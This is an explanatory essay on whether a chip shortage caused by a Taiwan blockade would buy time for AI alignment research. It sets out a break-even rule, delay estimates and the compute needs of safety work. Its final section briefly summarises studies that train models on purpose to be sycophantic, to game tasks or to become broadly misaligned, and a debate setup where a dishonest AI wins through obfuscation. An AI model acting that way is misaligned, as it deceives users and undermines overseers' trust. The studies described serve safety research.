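# Whether an AI slowdown caused by a chip shortage would buy time for alignment research

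## What it means for a chip shortage to buy time

Companies build frontier artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, on specialised chips that mostly come from Taiwan. The island makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026), and the American chip designer Nvidia relies almost entirely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. If a war or a naval blockade stopped those chips from leaving, the chips already in the data centres of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would go on working, so Infobae's prediction that these companies would have no hardware for training AI models is too strong. But they could not add the new chips they had planned on, and any AI system that needed the larger stock would arrive late. The question is whether the people trying to make such systems safe would gain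 anything from the delay.

A blockade of Taiwan could cause a chip shortage even without an invasion. "A blockade can keep you from shipping chips you already have buyers for," the portfolio manager Joe Tigay said in The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, likewise treats any conflict in the Taiwan Strait as a threat to the future of the American AI industry.

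*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the scenario most clearly. The writer observes that most AI forecasts assume a war over Taiwan would be a war about AI, but thinks it could easily come sooner and for older reasons, before either government takes seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. When the post appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The writer, who claims no expertise on China, thought the 2027 figure was perhaps a bit high, but also thought that neither figure covered blockades. The writer is more confident that a conflict would slow AI down, and considers it almost certain because chips would be cut off. The writer grants that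 the argument is much weaker for anyone who expects the decisive advances before 2030.

Many people who worry about AI would find some consolation in the delay, for reasons that predate the Taiwan question. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, records his view that faster progress in computer hardware is probably nothing to celebrate, because he judges the dangers of waiting without advanced AI to be smaller than the danger of the step to it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, listed cutting the computing power available for AI among the ways to slow it, and thought the first guess on whether to try slowing some AI research should be a strong "probably". Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the basic reason: "Safety progress takes time." If each generation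 of AI arrives before anyone has learned to control it, good work that was a year from completion is no help. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself.)

Applying this reasoning, which was not about war, to a war requires the further assumption that safety work keeps its usual pace while everything else slows. There are good reasons to doubt that. Safety researchers run experiments on the same chips as everyone else, and many of them work for the same companies and depend on the same investors. If their work slows as much as the rest of AI, a dangerous system might arrive a year later, but they will be no better prepared for it. The writer on LessWrong also worries that in wartime, governments treating AI as a security matter would leave "little room for safety research", but allows that enough mutual sabotage could delay AGI significantly.

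### What the chips are for

Compute is computing power from specialised AI chips. Companies use it to train models, run experiments and serve users. Running a finished model, for customers or the company's own staff, is called inference. R&D compute is the part used for experiments, training and automated research rather than for serving customers. Carlsmith points out that research, training and inference all depend on large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain. He also expects that researchers with less compute for experiments would find better algorithms more slowly, so a shortage would slow new ideas as well as limit the size of new models.

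Capability research improves what AI models can do, such as write software or work for hours without help. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. It includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), testing for dangerous behaviour, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The two categories overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is alignment work, but it also makes a better product, so a company's figure for its safety effort depends on who classifies the work.

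The safety share, the fraction of a company's compute that goes to safety research, also depends on which total is used. If a company puts half its compute into R&D and a tenth of that half into safety, its safety share is 10 percent of R&D compute but 5 percent of all compute. Anyone comparing two companies has to know which total each one uses.

Some kinds of alignment research need far more chips than others. Empirical alignment research learns from experiments on models. For example, a team might train a model to conceal a goal, then test whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it, and every repetition takes compute. Conceptual alignment research can largely continue through a chip shortage because it relies mainly on argument and mathematics, for instance to study whether a system with a goal will resist attempts to switch it off.

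That division may not last. Carlsmith regards human alignment researchers as "extremely scarce and slow" and hopes that AI systems will take over much of their work. If they do, even theoretical work will require chips, and a shortage will reduce the number of AI systems available to do research.

Compute elasticity measures how strongly the speed of research responds to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, four times the compute doubles the speed, and a quarter of the compute halves it. If *c* is compute as a fraction of its normal level and *e* is the elasticity, research runs at *c* to the power *e* times its normal speed. A shortage therefore makes no difference if the elasticity is zero, and slows research in proportion to the compute lost if it is one.

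### Why a shortage differs from a deliberate pause

Most writing on slowing AI assumes that people choose the slowdown and can therefore make exceptions to it. Carlsmith writes that "the point of capability restraint is to buy time," mainly for alignment research, much of it automated. He concludes that whoever designs a pause must set aside enough inference compute for that research and give the researchers access to sufficiently capable models. A pause can even leave safety teams better off than before. A company that stops training its next model has idle chips, and Carlsmith expects that a company dropping out of the race could put more of its resources into safety.

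Nobody chooses or designs a chip shortage for the sake of safety. It affects every use of chips, from the largest training run to the smallest alignment experiment, while customers continue to demand service. A shortage also doesn't determine how the remaining chips are used. A government might set rules for that, but there is little reason to expect them to favour safety. The LessWrong post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reworks *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from 2025, to include an invasion. In one branch, American leaders respond by giving the leading company its rivals' compute, which multiplies that company's compute by 2.5. The scenario is speculative and based on fiction, but it shows how a country could lose chips while its leading company gains them.

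A shortage also ends differently from deliberate restraint. Carlsmith would like restraint to work in stages, with developers waiting to move to each new level of AI until they can show that it is safe enough. A shortage ends when factories deliver chips again, whatever the state of alignment research.

A rival country might cause a chip shortage deliberately. An article in Lawfare suggests that if Chinese leaders decided the United States was nearing a breakthrough, they could look for ways to slow American AI. But their aim would be to weaken a rival, so they would have no reason to spare the chips used by an alignment team. Regulation would target the same supply chain. Carlsmith names TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, among the few firms that make compute a promising target for regulation.

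A shortage may be better than a pause at limiting an overhang, the stock of unused chips or methods that critics of pauses worry will build up during a slowdown and allow a fast catch-up afterwards. Some people have even argued for racing ahead so that the most advanced AI always uses most of the world's hardware and no such stock can form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this "a pretty bad argument" in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they think humanity is too far from solving alignment to race. During a pause, factories may keep making chips that nobody is allowed to use for training, whereas during a shortage those chips don't exist. Methods can still build up in a shortage, because researchers with too few chips have every incentive to do more with each one, and those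 efficiency gains remain when supply returns.

### The break-even rule

A chip shortage buys time to the extent that researchers make more alignment progress before AI reaches a given capability level than they would have without the shortage. The comparison has to hold the capability level fixed because the danger depends on what AI can do rather than on the date.

Let T0 be the number of months until AI reaches that level without a shortage, and T1 the number with one, both counted from the same day. Measure alignment progress in months of work at normal speed. Without the shortage, researchers complete T0 months of work. With it, they work for T1 months at an average speed *s*, a fraction of normal, and complete *s* × T1. So:

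bought time = *s* × T1 − T0

Alignment research gains only if *s*, its average speed as a fraction of normal, is greater than T0/T1. It breaks even if the two are equal and loses if *s* is smaller.

Suppose a shortage stretches the road from 36 months to 48. The break-even speed is 36/48, or 75 percent.

| Average speed of alignment research | Work completed in 48 months | Bought time |
|---|---|---|
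| 100 percent of normal | 48 months | 12 months |
| 90 percent | 43.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 75 percent | 36 months | none |
| 60 percent | 28.8 months | −7.2 months |

A twelve-month delay adds twelve months of safety only if the shortage leaves alignment research untouched. The most common mistake is to read only the top row, which shows the calendar delay, and overlook any slowdown in the research. If the research loses a tenth of its speed, that removes 4.8 of the twelve months, because the slowdown applies to all 48 months and not just to the extra year. At 60 percent of normal speed, researchers have a year longer but have still done less by the time the capability level arrives than they would have without the shortage.

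The rule uses average research speed, so a shortage can still buy time even if it slows research for a year. If researchers worked at half speed for the first 12 months and at full speed for the other 36, they would complete 42 months of work, six more than they would have without the shortage.

With an elasticity of 0.5, alignment research stays above 75 percent of normal speed as long as it keeps more than about 56 percent of its normal compute (0.75 squared), with staff and money unchanged. Suppose that capability research has the same elasticity and loses the same fraction of its compute, and that its speed alone determines when the level is reached. Capability research must then be running at 75 percent of normal speed, because the slowdown stretched 36 months to 48. Alignment research also runs at 75 percent, so the shortage buys no time.

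A chip shortage buys time for alignment research only if it slows that research less than it slows capabilities research. This could happen if alignment research needs fewer chips for each step forward, or if a company protects its safety team's allocation. The delay might also come mostly from something alignment work can do without, such as a final training run too big for the chips on hand. If the shortage slows both kinds of research equally, alignment research gains nothing, however long the shortage lasts.

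Even then, the delay could have other uses. Legislators would have more time to act and the public more time to notice the risks, though reckless developers and people misusing existing AI would also have more time. These effects may matter a great deal, but an estimate should count them separately from alignment progress.

An estimate of bought time needs five inputs:

1. **The length of the delay.** This supplies T0 and T1, and it depends on how fast other factories can replace Taiwan's output and how far better methods make up for missing chips.
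2. **The compute that alignment research needs.** Its elasticity matters, and so does its mix of empirical and conceptual work.
3. **The division of scarce chips.** Companies may hold the safety share steady, raise it or raid it for the sake of paying customers.
4. **Staff and money.** An alignment team with all its chips still slows down if war takes its researchers or its funders.
5. **The worth of the extra months.** The break-even rule counts every month of normal-speed work as equal, and they may not be. Some steps need serial research time, calendar time that nobody can shorten by adding people or machines because each step must wait for the one before. Timing matters as well. Grace records the objection that safety work probably goes best just before the risky AI arrives, which would make an early delay worth little. Months may be worth most in the takeoff period, between AI that fully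 automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work.

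## How long a shortage would delay more capable AI

In a shortage, companies would keep the chips they already have. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million H100s' worth was probably running. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power.) A blockade of Taiwan would stop the flow of new chips. The stock tripled in 2025, so without any deliveries that year, the world would have ended it with a third of the AI compute it actually had.

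The leading companies' compute is growing faster than the world's total, so a shortage would leave them further behind their plans. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a company growing at that rate received no chips for a year, it would have a quarter of the compute it had planned on, and after about 20 months it would have a tenth. Spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, and about threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

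A chip shortage may reduce AI capacity by more than the number of missing chips suggests. The world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If newer hardware accounts for the difference, losing a year of deliveries would affect AI agents more than simpler uses.

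Growth in AI computing power might have slowed even without a shortage, in which case a shortage would delay AI companies less. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. It also expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns first.

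A leading company can also increase its compute by taking over chips that others use. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI. But even if the two companies took every AI chip in the world, their compute would grow only five- to sevenfold, which equals 14 to 16 months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

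How far the supply of AI chips would fall depends on which factories stop. An advanced AI chip needs a logic chip to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC makes the logic chips and does the packaging, while two South Korean companies and one American company make the memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. If part of that capacity went offline, they could outbid phone and laptop makers for the rest. They could not make up for lost packaging or memory this way, because they already used over 90 percent of world supply in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Logic chips from factories outside Taiwan would be of little use to them until somebody built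 plants to package those chips.

### A tenth of the compute

Estimates of the delay come from mathematical models, because nobody has tested how a leading AI company would do with a tenth of its chips. The most direct estimate comes from a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a set of equations from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, AI progress is about 6 times slower with a tenth of the R&D compute, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

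The slowdown is smaller than tenfold because software keeps improving. The model measures capability by effective training compute (E), the total of all training operations to date, each weighted by the efficiency of the company's methods when it ran. Each year, E grows by T × S, where T is the number of training operations that year and S is the efficiency of the methods. If T falls to a tenth, E doesn't fall, because the company still has its best AI model, but for a given S it grows only a tenth as fast.

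Progress then partly recovers. Researchers keep finding better methods, so each new operation adds more to E than the last, and E's growth rate rises until it matches that of S. After that, the rate of progress depends on software improvements. These come more slowly than before because researchers can run fewer experiments and AI research agents, but the slowdown is less than tenfold. The company also needs better methods to reach each level of capability than it would have needed otherwise, so it will have used up more of the easy ideas by the time it gets there.

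Together these effects give the slowdown N:

N = (*r* × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here *r* is the factor by which a tenfold cut directly slows research on methods, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At a β of 1, doubling the efficiency of the methods halves how fast the same research effort improves them. N would equal *r* if ideas never got harder to find (a β of zero), and would approach 10 if they got harder very quickly. For illustration, an *r* of 3 and a β of 1 give a slowdown of about 5.5.

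Two simpler calculations give the wrong answer. One cuts E itself to a tenth, which exaggerates the slowdown because it treats the company as if it had lost its models and had to train them again. The other multiplies all past training by today's methods, as if a new technique could improve a training run from three years ago. This understates the slowdown, making a tenfold cut appear to slow progress by half or less.

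A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute implies a compute elasticity of about 0.78, the base-10 logarithm of 6. The 80 percent interval corresponds to elasticities from 0.54 to 0.90. At 0.78, a company with half its compute would take 1.7 times as long to make the same progress, and a company with a quarter of its compute would take about 3 times as long.

If the cut comes two years before AI automates coding, the median slowdown is about 5. These figures are less precise than they look. The forecasters asked AI researchers how strongly software progress depends on compute for experiments, so the result depends partly on those researchers' judgment. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. The model leaves out the delay from starting a new training run from scratch, so the real slowdown might be somewhat larger.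 It also assumes that the company cuts experiments, research agents and final training runs in the same proportion.

The estimate also assumes constant compute, comparing a company whose compute stays fixed with one whose compute stays fixed at a tenth of that level. Without a shortage, the company's compute would have kept growing, so the estimate fits best over a period too short for the stock of chips to change much, such as a fast takeoff. A takeoff that would have lasted 12 months with all the planned chips would last about three years with a quarter of them. For the years before takeoff, the growth of compute matters as much as its level.

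### Progress tied to compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate.

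In one model of AI progress, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eventually, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Both factors then depend on compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

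Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate would come 7 years later than on the old trend. That delay is longer because more of the progress needed for 80 percent would have to happen after growth slows.

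The 7-year figure is for a lasting slowdown, in which compute growth never returns to its old rate. After a blockade of Taiwan, growth might return to that rate within a year or two, so the figure applies only if chip production stays below its previous trend well into the 2030s.

The result also depends on the assumption that compute is the only limit on research into algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster on the same hardware. Adding human staff to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still lowers time-horizon growth by about 45 percent, instead of 50. To test the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each use the same algorithms at every size. Time horizon rose with training compute much as the theory predicts, but it levelled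 off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the test decisive.

Later measurements cast some doubt on their argument. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the seven months they started from. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, only a little faster than it had grown before. If the time horizon can grow that much faster without a matching rise in compute growth, something else contributes to progress, and a chip shortage might not affect it much.

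### Getting by on fewer chips

Many of the innovations behind today's AI models took few chips to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each one took. All 36 concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text. Researchers could have developed about half of them on no more than eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used a single machine with eight much older chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips at once for a brief test.

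Barnett concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the search for better algorithms. A Taiwan crisis would limit compute only mildly by that standard, since OpenAI would still have chips equivalent to more than a million H100s.

But these figures cover only the published experiments behind ideas that worked. Researchers also try many ideas that fail, and promising ideas need larger tests later. A company with a quarter of its planned chips can try fewer ideas, even if each successful one needed little compute. Barnett acknowledges this, and that the catalogue omits companies' secret methods and everything after pretraining. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. However, researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and drop bad ideas sooner, so past compute use overstates what they need.

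A separate argument is that AI researchers could do the thinking that saves experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research group Forethought published as a rough note, examines it with a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily compute and research labour, human or artificial, can replace each other. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed that extra labour alone cannot raise. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4, which would limit software progress to about 6 times today's speed. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times today's speed, and at 0 there is no limit.

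Forethought has several reasons for this optimism about labour. Studies of factories measure the effect of hiring more workers, so they are weak evidence about workers who become smarter or think faster. Better algorithms also let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. And over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of experiments anyone could run at close to full scale. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of effective training compute rising 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If that happened during a chip shortage, the shortage would do very little to delay more capable AI.

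The disagreement matters less than it seems for a shortage that comes before AI can do most of the research. If labour and compute start in balance, cutting K to a tenth makes research 3.2 times slower with ρ at 0 and 4.1 times slower with ρ at −0.4. With β at 1, as in the earlier illustration, those values of *r* give an overall slowdown of 5.6 to 6.4, close to the AI Futures estimate. The two sides disagree much more about what happens once AI supplies nearly unlimited research labour. But those AI researchers would run on chips, so a shortage would reduce L as well as K.

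### The price of one lost year

These views imply different delays from the same interruption. Suppose a company's compute normally grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Its effective compute then grows 14-fold a year. Suppose it then receives no chips for a year, after which its compute resumes growing fourfold a year.

If algorithms keep improving at their usual rate during that year, the company ends it with a quarter of the effective compute it had planned. Normal growth would close that gap in a little over six months, so that is the delay. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is closer to the rate in the AI Futures Model, the delay is only four and a half months. But if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute growth, algorithms also fall a year behind, and the delay is the full 12 months.

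Missed deliveries would delay more capable AI by the same number of months only under the strictest view of how research depends on compute. A partial interruption would cause a shorter delay. If deliveries stayed at the previous year's level, the company's stock would still grow by three-quarters, and its compute would be about seven months behind plan instead of twelve.

A delay can also be longer than the interruption if chip production grows more slowly afterwards because war has destroyed factories or deterred investment in new ones. In that case, the Whitfill projection is a better guide than the calculation for a single year.

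### The memory shortage of 2026

The industry already faces a serious shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which, according to Epoch AI, became the main bottleneck for AI chips in 2025 and will probably remain one through 2027. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Analysts estimate that supply will meet only about 60 percent of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*).

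AI companies nevertheless kept getting more chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025.

Much of the shortage fell on customers outside AI. Memory makers serve AI and server customers first because those buyers care less about price (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). Each bit of high-bandwidth memory also uses factory capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary memory. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, AI data centres will consume roughly 70 percent of the world's main computer memory in 2026, while people buying laptops or games consoles pay more.

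AI progress did not visibly slow either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and that the trend since 2024 is about 15 points a year. The gain of 16 points in 13 months matches that trend.

The memory shortage undermines any forecast that infers an AI slowdown from a chip shortage without accounting for which customers lose the chips. A disruption to packaging would be much harder to pass on to other customers, because AI already uses nearly all packaging capacity. The memory shortage doesn't refute the view that progress depends on compute, because AI companies had far more chips than the year before, though fewer than they wanted. It also gives little support to the view that labour can replace compute. OpenAI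 researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, and the index shows no matching acceleration, though it may be too early to see one.

The memory shortage also gives some idea of how long it takes to replace lost capacity. It is a more worrying comparison than the packaging bottleneck, which eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded its own plants. After an attack on Taiwan, TSMC itself would be in trouble. In memory, three experienced manufacturers are expanding in peacetime, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, yet recovery is expected about three years after the bottleneck began. Companies that had to replace Taiwan's factories with factories elsewhere would probably need at least as long.

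### Catching up afterwards

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares two simple pictures of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress resumes at its old rate and the delay is permanent. In the other, progress jumps to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts thinks the actual outcome would fall somewhere between the two.

The same two possibilities apply to chip supply. Take again the company whose compute normally grows fourfold a year, and count its stock at the start as 1:

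| | After year 1 | After year 2 | Compute behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 4 | 16 | none |
| No deliveries in year 1, then fourfold growth | 1 | 4 | 12 months |
| No deliveries in year 1, then the deliveries planned for year 2 | 1 | 13 | about 2 months |

The stock can recover quickly because, in a fast-growing industry, most chips in use at any time are new. In year 2 alone, the company had planned to buy 12 times its original stock. It could get those chips only if factories kept expanding throughout the crisis, so the bottom row is close to the best case. A short blockade that left the factories intact might lead to a similar recovery, but a war that destroyed them would not. A forecaster who counts only the chips missed before the blockade ends will overlook this rebound and overestimate the delay.

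AI Impacts says that overhang is not a concern when compute simply becomes more expensive. That is mostly right about idle chips, but finished chips would pile up in Taiwan if its factories kept running and ships couldn't leave. South Korean memory might also pile up, because there would be too few logic chips to use it with.

Unused methods would also accumulate in almost any shortage. Companies would immediately adopt methods that help with small training runs, which would shorten the delay from the start. But some methods help only at large scale, and companies couldn't use those until they had enough chips. They could then apply several years' worth at once.

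Governments and chip companies outside Taiwan would have strong reasons to build factories to replace Taiwan's lost capacity. If Taiwan's plants later reopened, the world could have more capacity than it had planned. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) already raises the risk of overcapacity after the present memory shortage.

Investment would also build up during a shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If they had no chips to buy, they would hold some of that money until supply recovered, and they would also have half-finished data centres with power already connected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's example that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. However,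 that judgment was about peacetime, and a war could ruin the investors as well as the supply chain.

After a shortage, AI progress probably wouldn't fully catch up to where it would have been. Companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and AI Impacts expects a huge run to go better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, talent and investment, which speed up further progress. A company that spends two years without better models to sell would miss some of this experience, revenue, talent and investment.

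Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a more dangerous kind of rebound. Under Plan A, a proposal from the group behind the AI Futures Model, the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep adding compute. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips and banned algorithms to dry tinder. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times more compute. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion 5 times faster, an explosion after the deal collapsed would run 25 times faster than without the deal. Forethought therefore leans towards pausing hardware first and letting software advance slowly.

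A chip shortage resembles that alternative in leaving less hardware available for a sudden advance in AI. But nobody would be holding back software during a shortage, and the chip supply would eventually recover. Suppose AI came close to automating its own development while chips were scarce, and supply then rose tenfold in a year or two. By the same rule of thumb, the remaining steps would take a fifth of the time. The shortage would have delayed the dangerous period but also shortened it. This matters because months late in AI development may be more useful for alignment research than earlier ones.

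### The leader's margin

The delay also affects how far ahead of its rivals the leading company is. A company with a six-month lead can spend several months on a safety problem and still be first, but one with a lead of only a few weeks will be much more reluctant to stop.

If a shortage slowed all developers equally, each one's lead over its rivals would last longer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. At half speed, their developers would need about eight months to cover the same ground, so the leading developer could spend more time on safety without being overtaken.

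But rivals might slow less than the leader. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which had the least of the five leading developers that Epoch AI compared. A company that stays ahead by adding chips faster than anyone else loses that advantage when nobody can add any. Its rivals can still copy its methods, and Barnett thinks rival countries already have enough hardware to develop new algorithms at today's pace. AI Impacts worries that legal limits on training compute could likewise use up the leader's lead and leave more companies competing at the front.

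The rebound could make this worse. New factories in several countries would sell chips to any company or government with enough money, and more of them could then afford to compete. A leader that expected this would have a reason to hurry before the chips arrived. If a shortage delayed dangerous AI by six months but cut the leader's margin from six months to two, the leader would have four fewer months to pause and check its most dangerous models before a competitor could overtake it.

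## How much compute alignment research needs

How much time a chip shortage would buy depends on how much it would also slow alignment research. Nobody has measured this, but many safety papers now report how much compute their experiments used, which gives a rough idea of which kinds of work a shortage would slow.

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI tools for scientists, priced H100 rentals in September 2026, and its smaller set-up comes to between $2 and $3.50 an hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At $3 per GPU-hour, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 50 GPU-hours.

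### Proofs and small models

Conceptual and mathematical work needs almost no chips. For example, in one line of research, AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge. A dishonest system can win by making an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is an attempt to find debate rules that provably prevent this.

Theorists can work without chips, but applying their methods to a frontier model would take a lot of them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies how a weak verifier can check the work of a much stronger system, the prover, by returning it to an earlier state before each question. The experiments are only a proof of concept on small circuits, but at the largest sizes tested, the prover does about 60 times as much work as it would take to run the computation directly. The method also assumes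 that saving and restoring the prover takes no compute, whereas every restore of a real AI model requires copying the model's state.

Experiments on small models are also cheap. Interpretability researchers often break a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to something a person can recognise. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) tested features that are either on or off, instead of varying in strength. In an open model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the on-off features scored higher on all four measures of interpretability, though the researchers ran that comparison only once. The project took about 600 hours on A100 chips, including 100 for preliminary experiments. At $3 an hour, that is $1,800, the cost of 12 hours of a safety researcher's time.

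Other projects used even less compute. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a study of alignment training, used 153 A100-hours in total. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to recognise unsafe prompts. It used 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s, which are gaming chips, and cost $88.60 in total.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) used more compute, about 550 A100-hours and 1,500 hours on cheaper A40s. It examined how a model's alignment drifts when someone trains it for a new task. Its models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers say larger ones would require "industrial-scale resources".

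### Models misaligned on purpose

To test whether a method removes a dangerous tendency, researchers need a model that has one, so they often train the tendency into a model themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did this to study consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when a question comes in different forms. It found that this training can strengthen bad tendencies the model already has.

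Making a misaligned model takes surprisingly few training examples. In one study, researchers used about 20 to produce a sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, and about 1,000 to produce one that games its tasks. They repeated each training run five times on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but did each run only once on models of 70 billion parameters because they didn't have the compute for more.

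*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training, in which teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave generally. The whole project used roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, one chip at a time. The paper estimates that 100 training runs on a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 80 GPU-hours, or less than an hour each.

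### Work at the scale of the frontier

Alignment research needs more compute when researchers have to train models from scratch. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studies how unsafe pictures in the training data of image generators lead to unsafe output. The researchers couldn't answer this by adjusting a finished model, because they needed to see the effect of the original data, so they did 21 training runs with different data and settings. The first round of experiments took about 3,400 H100-hours, or about $10,000 at $3 an hour, and a later round took 2,900 hours on newer, more powerful chips. That is a lot of money for a university group, but OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied the 3,400 H100-hours in about seven seconds.

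The best-known claim that alignment research needs enormous amounts of compute comes from interpretability. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They thought a full list would probably be orders of magnitude longer than theirs. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

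Researchers have since turned to more modest goals. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models with most of their internal connections set to zero, so that the ones that matter are easier to trace. Its authors think it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model this way or to train a readable one from scratch. They would rather build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and then look for the same circuits in bigger models. They also suggest explaining only a narrow part of what a frontier model does, which they say would take less compute.

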